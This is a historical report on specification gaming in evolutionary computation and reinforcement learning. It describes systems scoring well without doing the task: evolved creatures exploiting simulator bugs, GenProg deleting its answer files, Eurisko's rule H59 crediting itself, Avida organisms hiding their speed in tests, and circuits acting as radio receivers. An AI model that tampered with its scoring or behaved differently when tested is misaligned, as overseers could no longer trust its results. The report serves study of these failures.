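# Evolutionary Computation and Reinforcement-Learning Anecdotes behind Specification Gaming

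## What evolutionary algorithms and learning agents are told to maximize

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal terms of an objective but not its author's intent. In artificial intelligence, this means a program scores well on a task without doing it. Researchers have encountered such programs since the 1980s, first in evolutionary computation, where a computer breeds solutions to a problem, and later in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many of these cases were shared only as funny stories within a laboratory. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers in AI safety (the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it) collected the stories and connected them to a separate body of theory about agents that seize control of their own reward signal. They saw the stories and theory together as a warning about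 more capable systems.

### Two loops

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. A candidate can be anything a computer can store as a list of values, such as a circuit layout, the body of a simulated animal, the settings of a controller, or a piece of program code. The first population is usually random and nearly useless. The algorithm runs every candidate and scores it with a *fitness function*, a rule the researcher wrote beforehand. It picks the better scorers as parents, copies them, and varies the copies, either by altering a few values at random (mutation) or by splicing together parts of two parents (crossover). The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the algorithm repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of generations. The best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm is the *genetic algorithm*.

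This loop doesn't require any understanding of the problem. A candidate that scores 7 tends to leave more offspring than one that scores 5, regardless of how it got that score. This is the method's main attraction, because it can produce designs that no engineer would have thought of, though it can also produce ones that any engineer would reject.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single learner, the *agent*, whose behavior changes with experience. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. It then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number given by a *reward function*. The agent's *policy* maps everything it has done and observed so far to probabilities for its next action. A learning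 rule updates the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of machine-learning anecdotes, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

The agent learns to maximize its total reward over the long run, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. At γ = 0.95, a point earned twenty steps from now counts for about 0.36 of a point today. The agent will therefore accept a delay, or even a loss, if enough reward follows.

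Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning differ in how they score behavior, among other ways. A fitness function often gives one score for a candidate's whole trial run, while a reward function can give one at every step. But both methods search for behavior that makes a number large, and neither has access to the goal that led someone to choose that number. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the related point that, for agents in general, the performance measure is not part of the agent's program, because an outside judge applies it. A reinforcement-learning agent does receive the numbers, but they don't include the reasons for them.

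### Proxies

A *proxy objective* is a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. Dharna and colleagues explain that designers may need one because the true objective is achieved too rarely for an agent to learn from it, or because it is hard to state precisely. Their example of a rarely achieved objective is winning NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but learning agents win so seldom that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues also give the example of a suitably polite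 conversational tone, which anyone can more or less recognize but nobody can define with a formula.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart (2006) says, in substance, that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody starts to use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

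Proxies can still be useful. A person who plays NetHack in the ordinary way probably picks up points while making progress, so the score is a fair guide for that person. But the link between score and progress holds for the behavior the designer had in mind, and an optimizer searches outside it. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article that did much to establish the term, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) add that a slight error in the objective may do no harm while the algorithm is weak, because a weak algorithm never finds the intricate solution that exploits the error, whereas a strong one might. If they are right, a good result with a poor learner is weak evidence that the same score will be safe with a better one.

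### A cleaning robot

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every gram of dirt it collects, in a room that holds 10 grams. Cleaning the room once earns 10 points, and then there is no dirt left to collect. But the robot can also empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. If it collects the 10 grams 20 times, it earns 200 points. The room ends up no cleaner than if the robot had cleaned it once, and it is dirty for much of the time in between.

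Russell and Norvig gave an early version of this example in a footnote, warning that an agent judged by the dirt it cleans up might bring in a fresh load every morning. They recommended measuring how clean the floor is instead. In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the robot dumps its own dirt and cleans it up again, as in the version above. A University of Washington course still used the example in autumn 2024, and its slides include the question of whether a large penalty for dumping, or a small one for moving, would help.

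With these numbers, a penalty for dumping helps. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every gram it dumps. Twenty rounds of collecting require 19 rounds of dumping in between, so the robot scores 200 minus 190, or 10 points, the same as if it cleaned once and dumped nothing. With a small added penalty for movement, cleaning once scores higher.

In a variation on this example, the robot's points depend on a sensor that weighs incoming dirt, and the robot can reach the sensor. It alters the sensor to read 200 grams when no dirt has come in.

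| What the robot does | Points at 1 per gram collected | Points with 1 deducted per gram dumped | Dirt removed from the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room once | 10 | 10 | 10 grams |
| Collects 20 times, dumps 19 times | 200 | 10 | 10 grams |
| Alters the sensor to read 200 grams | 200 | 200 | 0 grams |

The deduction that stopped the dumping has no effect on the altered sensor. In the dumping case, the sensor works perfectly and every gram in the total did pass through the robot, but the rule rewards the wrong thing, and a better rule fixes the problem. This is *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a reward function that gives high reward to undesired behavior, while the process that produces the reward stays intact. In the sensor case, even a flawless rule would produce worthless points, because the robot has corrupted the rule's input. This is *reward tampering*, in which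 the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, whether its sensors, its code or the stored value of the reward itself. Leike and colleagues, who discussed the two together under these names in 2018, point out that they may need different remedies. To prevent gaming, the designer has to make the reward more accurate, whereas preventing tampering requires protecting the hardware and software that deliver it.

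The distinction is less sharp than the table suggests. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a floor of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward depends on how many squares a cheap sensor reads as not dirty, which is close to the textbook's advice to reward a clean floor. Osei first ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt with rugs reached a sensor score of 24.0 and disposed of nothing. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four patches. The two policies had nearly the same sensor score, but using rugs takes much less work.

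Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor score for 500 episodes. It finished at 23 points, with two patches of dirt under rugs and none in the bin. A second network, which lost points for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end, also finished at 23, but it used no rugs and put two of the four patches in the bin. Half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The comparison rests on one layout and one final run of each network. Osei also reports sensor gains of 2 and 3 for the two networks, which is a little odd because both finished on the same reading and should have started from the same floor. The experiment is good enough to show that a learner can discover the rug trick unaided, but it is weak evidence that the second network's training fixes the problem.

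The rug could count as either gaming or tampering. It is gaming on the definitions above, because the sensor, the code and the stored reward all work as Osei built them, and Osei also calls it gaming. But Leike and colleagues list the observations behind a reward among the things an agent can tamper with, and a rug over the dirt changes what the sensor observes.

### Names

Writers often use *reward hacking* and *specification gaming* as synonyms. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and they include reward tampering in it. Leike and colleagues use reward hacking as the general term, with gaming and tampering as its two sources. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both terms under one heading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*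 (2026), however, reserves reward hacking for exploits that a model learns during training and uses specification gaming for how it exploits a flawed task after release. This distinction is useful for language models, which constantly receive new instructions, but of little use for a genetic algorithm that has only ever had one task.

From here on, this report uses *reward hacking* to mean getting high reward, or high fitness, in a way the designer did not intend. The term covers both reward gaming and reward tampering. *Specification gaming* means the same thing and appears mainly in discussions of work that uses that term. Later researchers have proposed formal definitions, but the informal one is enough to understand the early cases.

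Whether a solution counts as specification gaming depends entirely on what the designer intended, so a strange solution isn't necessarily a hack. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, as everybody intended, so people call it creative. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as their examples of gaming and concede that they have no objective way to separate creative solutions from gaming. They also note that someone who is only testing a learning algorithm may welcome an exploit as proof that the algorithm is good at finding reward. The same exploit is a failure for someone who needs the intended task done.

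### Threat models and the question of priority

A *threat model* is an account of how a system could come to do harm, with the cause and the steps that follow. "The robot dumped its dirt and collected it again" is an anecdote. In one possible threat model built on it, the designer rewards the robot for each gram of dirt collected, the robot learns the dumping trick in training, the designer watches the score rise but never looks at the floor, and a customer installs the robot somewhere that dirt does damage. Each step is a claim that somebody could check, and the chain fails if any of them is false, for example if designers always do look at the floor.

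Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought reward hacking to wide attention with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They sorted possible accidents by where the design process went wrong, and put reward hacking among those that come from a wrong objective. Their example was a cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision or cover messes with something it can't see through. They wrote that there was less prior work on wrong objectives than on problems in the learning process, perhaps because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way.

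But by 2016, the cleaning agent that makes work for itself had been in a leading textbook for 21 years. Russell and Norvig also hinted at the sensor problem in the same 1995 chapter. They rejected asking an agent how well it had done, partly because some agents would delude themselves. Were the threat models of 2016 to 2018 new knowledge, or new names for what practitioners already knew?

Research on specification gaming would add to what practitioners already knew if it drew a distinction that changes the remedy, as the one between gaming and tampering may do, or correctly predicted when the problem gets worse. A new name alone would add little. It is hard to compare the research fairly with earlier knowledge, because much of what practitioners knew was never published. According to Dharna and colleagues, people in evolutionary computation and artificial life mostly shared their stories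 informally until a group of them compiled a collection. A gap in the literature before 2016 is therefore poor evidence that practitioners were unaware of the problem, though it doesn't show that anyone had drawn the general conclusion either.

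## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited their tests, from the 1980s to the 2010s

Most of the early cases come from programs that bred candidates inside a simulated world or ran them against a set of tests. Scores in these programs can go wrong because the measure rewards something the researcher doesn't want, the simulator allows things that are impossible in the real world, or the candidates can affect the scoring itself. Some of the researchers described their systems in detail at the time. For several of the best-known incidents, though, the accounts are recollections given years later, often for the 2018 anecdote collection, so their details are somewhat less reliable.

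### Measures that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual animals made of rectangular blocks. A creature's genes described the size of each block, the joints between the blocks, and a control circuit that took in sensor readings and put out forces at the joints. Body and circuit evolved together, so Sims didn't have to design either. A typical population held 300 creatures. The best-scoring fifth survived each generation, and survivors with higher scores had more offspring. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes separate simulations in which creatures were selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, or competing for control of a green cube.

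For walking, the score was horizontal speed during a short trial of perhaps ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs, or at least some kind of crawling, but early runs produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over. When a rigid pole 10 meters high topples, its center of mass starts 5 meters up and lands about 5 meters to one side. Over a ten-second trial, that averages half a meter per second without any muscles. A random population contains many bodies that can fall and hardly any that can walk, so falling had a large early advantage.

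Sims fixed the trial without changing how he measured speed. He first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's center of mass had sunk as low as it would go. A tall creature now fell over before the trial began, so it could no longer gain speed by falling.

Sims based his swimming score on the distance that a creature's center of mass traveled per unit of time. He used the maximum distance from the starting point, so that a creature swimming in circles would earn little. He also gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the trial, because a creature could otherwise do well with one big push at the start. He may have foreseen these problems rather than run into them, but either way he needed several rules to reward steady swimming.

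Peter Krčah, who evolved similar block creatures in the 2000s, had more trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and the winners were tall towers that stood still. He then scored how far from the ground a creature raised the block that had been lowest at the start, which gave a motionless tower nothing. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the head came down. This somersault scored highly because the foot had been the lowest block at the start.

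Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at every moment, this definition rules out both of Krčah's exploits. The tower's lowest part never leaves the ground, and by the time the pole's foot is in the air, the head is the lowest part and is about to hit the floor. The two definitions differ by a few words, so it would be easy to write the wrong one without noticing.

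GenProg, a program-repair system that Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, takes a faulty program and a set of tests, breeds altered versions of the program, and favors the ones that pass more tests. For a faulty sorting program, the test checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg found a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items to be out of order. The test's author had assumed that a sorting program would return the items it was given. A second check, that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, would reject the empty list whenever the input had items.

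In all these cases the simulator and the scoring code worked as written. The tall creatures did move sideways, Krčah's pole did lift its foot, and an empty list is sorted. This is the plainest form of reward gaming, and a better measure fixes it.

### Simulators that allowed the impossible

Some of Sims's other creatures gained energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic, a problem that a better measure would not have fixed. He later recalled that some swimmers twitched small body parts very fast and moved through the water at speeds no real animal of that build could reach.

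A simulator calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a small step in time, and repeats. Euler's method, the simplest, treats velocity and force as constant during each step. Suppose a weight on a frictionless spring swings with angular frequency ω, and each step has length h. The weight's energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + ω²h² at every step. At ωh = 0.1 the gain is 1 percent per step, and after 100 steps the weight has about 2.7 times the energy it started with. At twice the frequency, the gain per step is four times as large, so such an error would reward rapid twitching. Sims's published simulator instead used a method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error gets too large.

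Other creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. A real body can't propel itself by pushing only on itself, but a bug in how Sims's simulator handled momentum made this possible. Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He considered evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one.

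Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, encountered a simulator fault while evolving control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), he used genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums every 10 meters. It has to stop the aircraft within 335 meters without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceeding the force that the airframe can stand.

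The score was a sum of penalties over 25 test landings, so zero was perfect. Feldt gave partial credit for near misses so that evolution could favor a program that almost stopped the aircraft over one that never braked. A program that let the aircraft run past the limit got at least 80 percent of the maximum penalty for overrunning, and the other 20 percent depended on the aircraft's speed at that point.

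In the famous story about this system, some programs earned perfect scores by applying an enormous force. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space. A 16-bit whole number, for example, can run from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the largest value gives 0, which is called overflow. In the story, the force at the aircraft's hook became so large that it overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Because zero force broke no limit, a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart counted as gentle.

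This story comes from later recollection, and it has changed in the retelling. The web page *A perfect score* quotes a 2018 Atlantic article by Derek Thompson in which an algorithm is supposed to work out how to land an airplane and crashes it repeatedly. Feldt's programs actually controlled a brake on the ground. In the version in the 2018 collection, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious because he knew the problem was hard. He found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm and then checked the simulator, where the fault was.

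Feldt's published results look like those of a hard problem. He ran the system 80 times, with 1,000 programs in each population and 200 generations per run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average, these programs met all the requirements in 87 percent of landings, with the best at 96 percent and the worst at 64 percent. Five days of computing with a working simulator produced no perfect brake, which supports Feldt's reason for distrusting the early results.

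Any set of rules that stands in for part of the world can serve as a simulator, and it can have gaps just as a physics program can. The most thoroughly documented exploits from this period came from the rulebook of a war game. They were found by Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had conceived in 1976. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, to concepts in some field, and could invent new concepts and heuristics. Each concept and heuristic had a Worth, a number between 0 and 1,000 that recorded how useful it had been.

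In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the Traveller game, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on futuristic warships. The rules for building and fighting them ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko altered its fleets, fought simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Lenat described this as an evolution process guided by heuristics. It took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours of running time, he looked through the results and threw out heuristics he thought were wrong. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the final design and the program 40 percent.

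Most entrants brought about 20 huge ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It won because losing ships one at a time hurts less when there are more of them. The fleet also exploited a rule that a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit reduced the crew to 100 and the ship fought on as before.

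Eurisko found another odd design by accident. In one simulated battle, a fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko turned this into a design rule and put one such ship in its fleet. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave this ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs, and then start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

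The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. Eurisko designed a new fleet of fast, unarmored ships and won again. The organizers changed the rules again for 1983.

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game, with perhaps little application to real ships. He didn't regard this as a defect, because his goal was to win the tournament, and he thought that Eurisko's lack of common sense had helped it to look where human players would not. The tournament directors were chagrined. Whether the fleet counts as reward hacking therefore depends on whose intentions are considered. The fleet did what Lenat wanted, but it won in a way that didn't fit what the game's designers had meant their rules to represent.

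### Candidates that got at the scoring

Charles Ofria's digital organisms exploited the scoring process without changing it. Ofria co-developed Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete for space and processor time. He wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He set the system to pause after every mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and remove it if it was faster than its parent.

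The replication rate held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria later recalled that he had given the organisms the same inputs every time in the test environment, and that these differed from the inputs in the main environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They looked dead in the test, and therefore no faster than their parents, but copied themselves at full speed in the main environment.

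Ofria made the test inputs as random as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and would then gain the speed-up about half the time. Ofria finally dropped the separate test, tracked replication rates in the main population, and removed any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

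The organisms didn't need to know they were in a test. Ofria's filter killed the fast mutants that showed their speed in the test and spared those that didn't, whatever the reason. Over many generations, this selected for hiding. The case doesn't fit neatly into the division between gaming and tampering. The organisms left the test and its records alone, which suggests gaming. But a better definition of replication speed wouldn't have helped, because the measurement was accurate in the environment where Ofria made it.

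Eurisko produced a much clearer case of tampering. The program recorded the creator of each concept, which mattered because a heuristic that led to good results was worth using again. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* recounts that every concept listed Lenat as its creator when the Traveller experiments began, and that more and more listed a heuristic as the program went on.

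One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat recalls being excited by it but unable to see why it was so good until he monitored it carefully. Whenever another part of the program came up with a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose though it had contributed nothing. In a later article on the website LessWrong, Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox also describe the rule taking unearned credit, but by naming itself as the creator of other useful heuristics. Lenat's account is preferable because he was there and published it in 1983.

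The repair was harder than changing a formula because Eurisko's heuristics could read and modify the program's own code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code at a protected level that the rest of the system could not alter. DeepMind researchers recommended the same remedy for tampering 35 years later.

In a second incident, during an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", Eurisko created a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Because this heuristic was also machine-made, it was one of the first that the program eliminated. The episode is unrelated to scoring well, but it shows how much a rule could do in a system with no protected parts.

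The other case of tampering involved GenProg. In some experiments the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After some generations, perfect scores appeared, although the programs were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files. The scoring code then had nothing to compare the output with and counted this as a perfect match. The other candidates got perfect scores too, including ones that had done nothing unusual. Like the story of the empty list, this one comes from accounts the people involved gave afterwards. The obvious fix is to store the correct output where candidate programs can't change or delete it.

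The early record includes reward tampering as well as badly chosen measures. Eurisko's rule H59 falsified a stored record that Eurisko used to rate it, and a program generated by GenProg deleted an input to the scoring code. Neither case was dangerous, so they don't refute the suggestion in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that dangerous reward hacking may take quite a sophisticated agent. But the tampering itself didn't require sophistication. H59 was a single rule and the file-deleting program was a random variation on a broken one, but both had permission to write to data used in scoring them.

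### Repair by repeated trial

Researchers followed much the same routine in these cases. They wrote a fitness function, ran the algorithm, and found that the winner had done something they didn't intend. They then added a condition or fixed a loophole and ran it again. Krčah used at least two definitions of jumping, Ofria wrote three versions of his filter, and the organizers of the Traveller tournament changed the rules every year.

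The routine works only if somebody looks at what the candidates do, because the score alone can't reveal the problem. In most of the cases, a researcher looked because the results were too good. Krčah's jumps had improved nearly tenfold, Feldt's early programs had solved a hard problem at once, and H59 had almost the highest Worth possible. An exploit that raised the score modestly would have been much easier to miss. Researchers stop the routine when the latest winner looks right, but it may contain an exploit that nobody has recognized, or further search might find another.

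Most practitioners treated these exploits as bugs to fix and stories to tell. Sims offers a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers" that shows unexpected ways of cheating. Lenat introduced the behavior of H59 as a strange bug. Eurisko also exposed a more ordinary bug, a small fault in a version of the programming language Lisp. It tried putting a quick test for identical objects before a slower test for equality. To Lenat's surprise, this made the program faster, even though the slower test should already have been quick for identical objects. The fault was soon corrected.

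Some researchers turned that attitude into a method. Marc Schoenauer and colleagues titled a 1999 paper *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers*. A debugger helps programmers find faults in code. If an evolutionary algorithm can do the same for a fitness function, then a bizarre winner is useful because it points to the part of the function that needs work.

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, used 400 evolved brake programs to find out what was wrong with the specification before anybody wrote the real software. Many programs failed in odd clusters of landings. He traced the clusters to the limit on hook force, which the requirements gave only for certain combinations of weight and speed, and suggested asking the client whether a continuous limit would be wiser. Some programs protected the pilot of a light aircraft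 but overran the runway with a heavy one, and others did the opposite, which suggested a real conflict between the two requirements.

None of the 400 programs overloaded the cable. Feldt concluded that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that the client could perhaps save money on a weaker one. This is reasonable, but a simulator that underestimated large forces would also show no overloads. Nothing in his results suggests that it did, but anyone using evolved programs to decide how strong a cable must be should check the force calculation first.

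Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), used evolutionary search to find tests instead of programs. He built a prototype workbench that evolves test cases for a piece of software and shows the developer the ones that bring out unexpected behavior. In a case study, the tests exposed faults in both the software and its specification. Feldt noted that a failure has no meaning without a specification to judge it by, so when software and specification disagree, either could be wrong. Other researchers were doing related work at the time, and one group whose work he reviewed had searched for and found inputs that made a real safety-critical system raise errors. Evolutionary search was now being used because it tends to find the weak spot in whatever it runs against.

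Feldt was less hopeful about using evolved programs directly. They used the programming language in ways that people found hard to follow, and he doubted that anyone would trust critical software they didn't understand.

His 1998 paper also contains something close to a threat model, although he didn't call it that. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote, hoping they won't all fail on the same input. Feldt wanted to evolve the versions instead of paying teams to write them. But the same simulator and fitness function would then evaluate every version, and Feldt warned that this makes the evaluation environment "a single point of failure". If it has a fault like the overflow, evolution can produce the same exploit in all the versions, and voting won't catch it.

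## Evolved circuits that used the physics of the laboratory, 1996 to 2002

A simulator contains only what someone programmed into it, including any mistakes. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex in England used an evolutionary algorithm to design electronic circuits, and he tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator. His colleague Paul Layzell later did the same with individual transistors. Both got circuits that no engineer would have designed. Thompson's final circuit performed the task he had set. Half of Layzell's runs also succeeded, but some of his other circuits scored well without performing the task.

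### A chip that told two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Each cell on the chip can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbors. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits described the settings of these cells, and the algorithm evolved a population of 50 such strings.

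*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Its output should hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A clock, or a resistor and capacitor to time the waves, would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the cells couldn't distinguish periods so much longer than their own delays.

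To score a candidate, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the averages for the two tones. The measuring circuit read the two frequencies about 0.7 percent differently, which gave a small score to useless circuits that copied their input. These should have scored zero, because a square wave spends half its time high at any frequency. The search got stuck on them, and Thompson canceled the error with a correction factor for each tone.

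The best circuit in the first generation output 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 2,800, it could distinguish the tones with some glitches, the last of which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the algorithm run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

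He then looked for cells that the final circuit didn't need. A program repeatedly picked a random cell, held its output at a constant value, and kept the change if the circuit performed as well as before. Thompson found that the circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Disabling one of them, in the top left corner, caused only stray pulses or a short delay in switching. Disabling another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

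Later measurements found no detectable activity in the circuit while the input was high, yet it settled on the right output within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped. Something in the chip was storing information about how long the pulse had lasted. One guess is stray capacitance, the ability of any wiring to hold a small charge.

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case had stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones briefly flickered to the wrong voltage.

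To test how much the circuits depended on particular pieces of silicon, he loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old region scored about 7 percent lower in the new one. Another circuit came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

### How the story changed

Popular accounts make this circuit more fragile than it was. In the New Scientist feature *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) counted 32 essential cells plus five unconnected ones, and reported that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five. Damn Interesting's *on the origin of circuits* (2007) gives the total as 37 and states that disabling any one of the five destroys the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson gave a total of 32, which is most naturally read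 as including the unconnected cells, and he doesn't say how many of those there were. Disabling a single one could do very little harm. Damn Interesting also names magnetic flux as the most likely cause of the unconnected cells' influence, whereas Thompson only listed possibilities.

Many retellings add that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson's 1997 paper describes moving it only within one chip, but in later tests it performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

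The popular version of Thompson's experiment fits a more recent one better. The manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, and for years researchers had no documented equivalent. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose settings other people had decoded. They had not yet reproduced the tone circuit, but they evolved one that pulsed at a chosen rate. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. Heating the chip it had evolved on to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output stopped.

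### An oscillator that was a receiver

An oscillator is a circuit that generates a repeating signal. Its timing normally comes from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator without capacitors, because large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, and the algorithm evolved the switch settings toward a target frequency of 25 kilohertz.

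Bird and Layzell presented the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* in 2002. In preliminary runs, Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This failed because ten transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet, so nearly every candidate scored nothing. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output signal, even if it was only noise. Feldt had given partial credit in his aircraft brake experiment for the same reason.

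The equipment took 20 readings of the output, one every 100 microseconds. If the average frequency was 60 hertz or lower, the score was the signal's strength. Above 60 hertz, the circuit earned a bonus that grew as the frequency approached the target and shrank if the readings varied. Layzell chose this cutoff because British mains electricity hums at 50 hertz, and he didn't want to mistake hum leaking in from outside for oscillation.

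Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with a strength of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory rather than generating their own signal. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near them.

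A receiver could satisfy this fitness function because the function measured only the signal at the output, not where the oscillation came from. An amplified radio wave has both strength and a frequency. The signal had to look steady only for the 2 milliseconds that the 20 readings took, and some of the radio signals were stable for that long.

Whitley and colleagues scored circuits by counting how often the voltage rose past a threshold in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later readings the count was off by as much as 100. They suggested that a one-second test might be too short to enforce a regular beat.

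The press also simplified the radio story. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reported that a circuit had "stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver". This is fair but incomplete, because half of Layzell's runs had succeeded, producing what Bird and Layzell describe as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. People also misremember Thompson's chip as the one that became a radio.

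### Creative solutions and gamed ones

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later cited the radio as a case of reward hacking. Thompson's circuit usually counts as creative. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines creativity as producing something both original and effective. It places Thompson's circuit among the "legitimate solutions" that exceeded expectations, rather than those that subverted the experimenter's intent.

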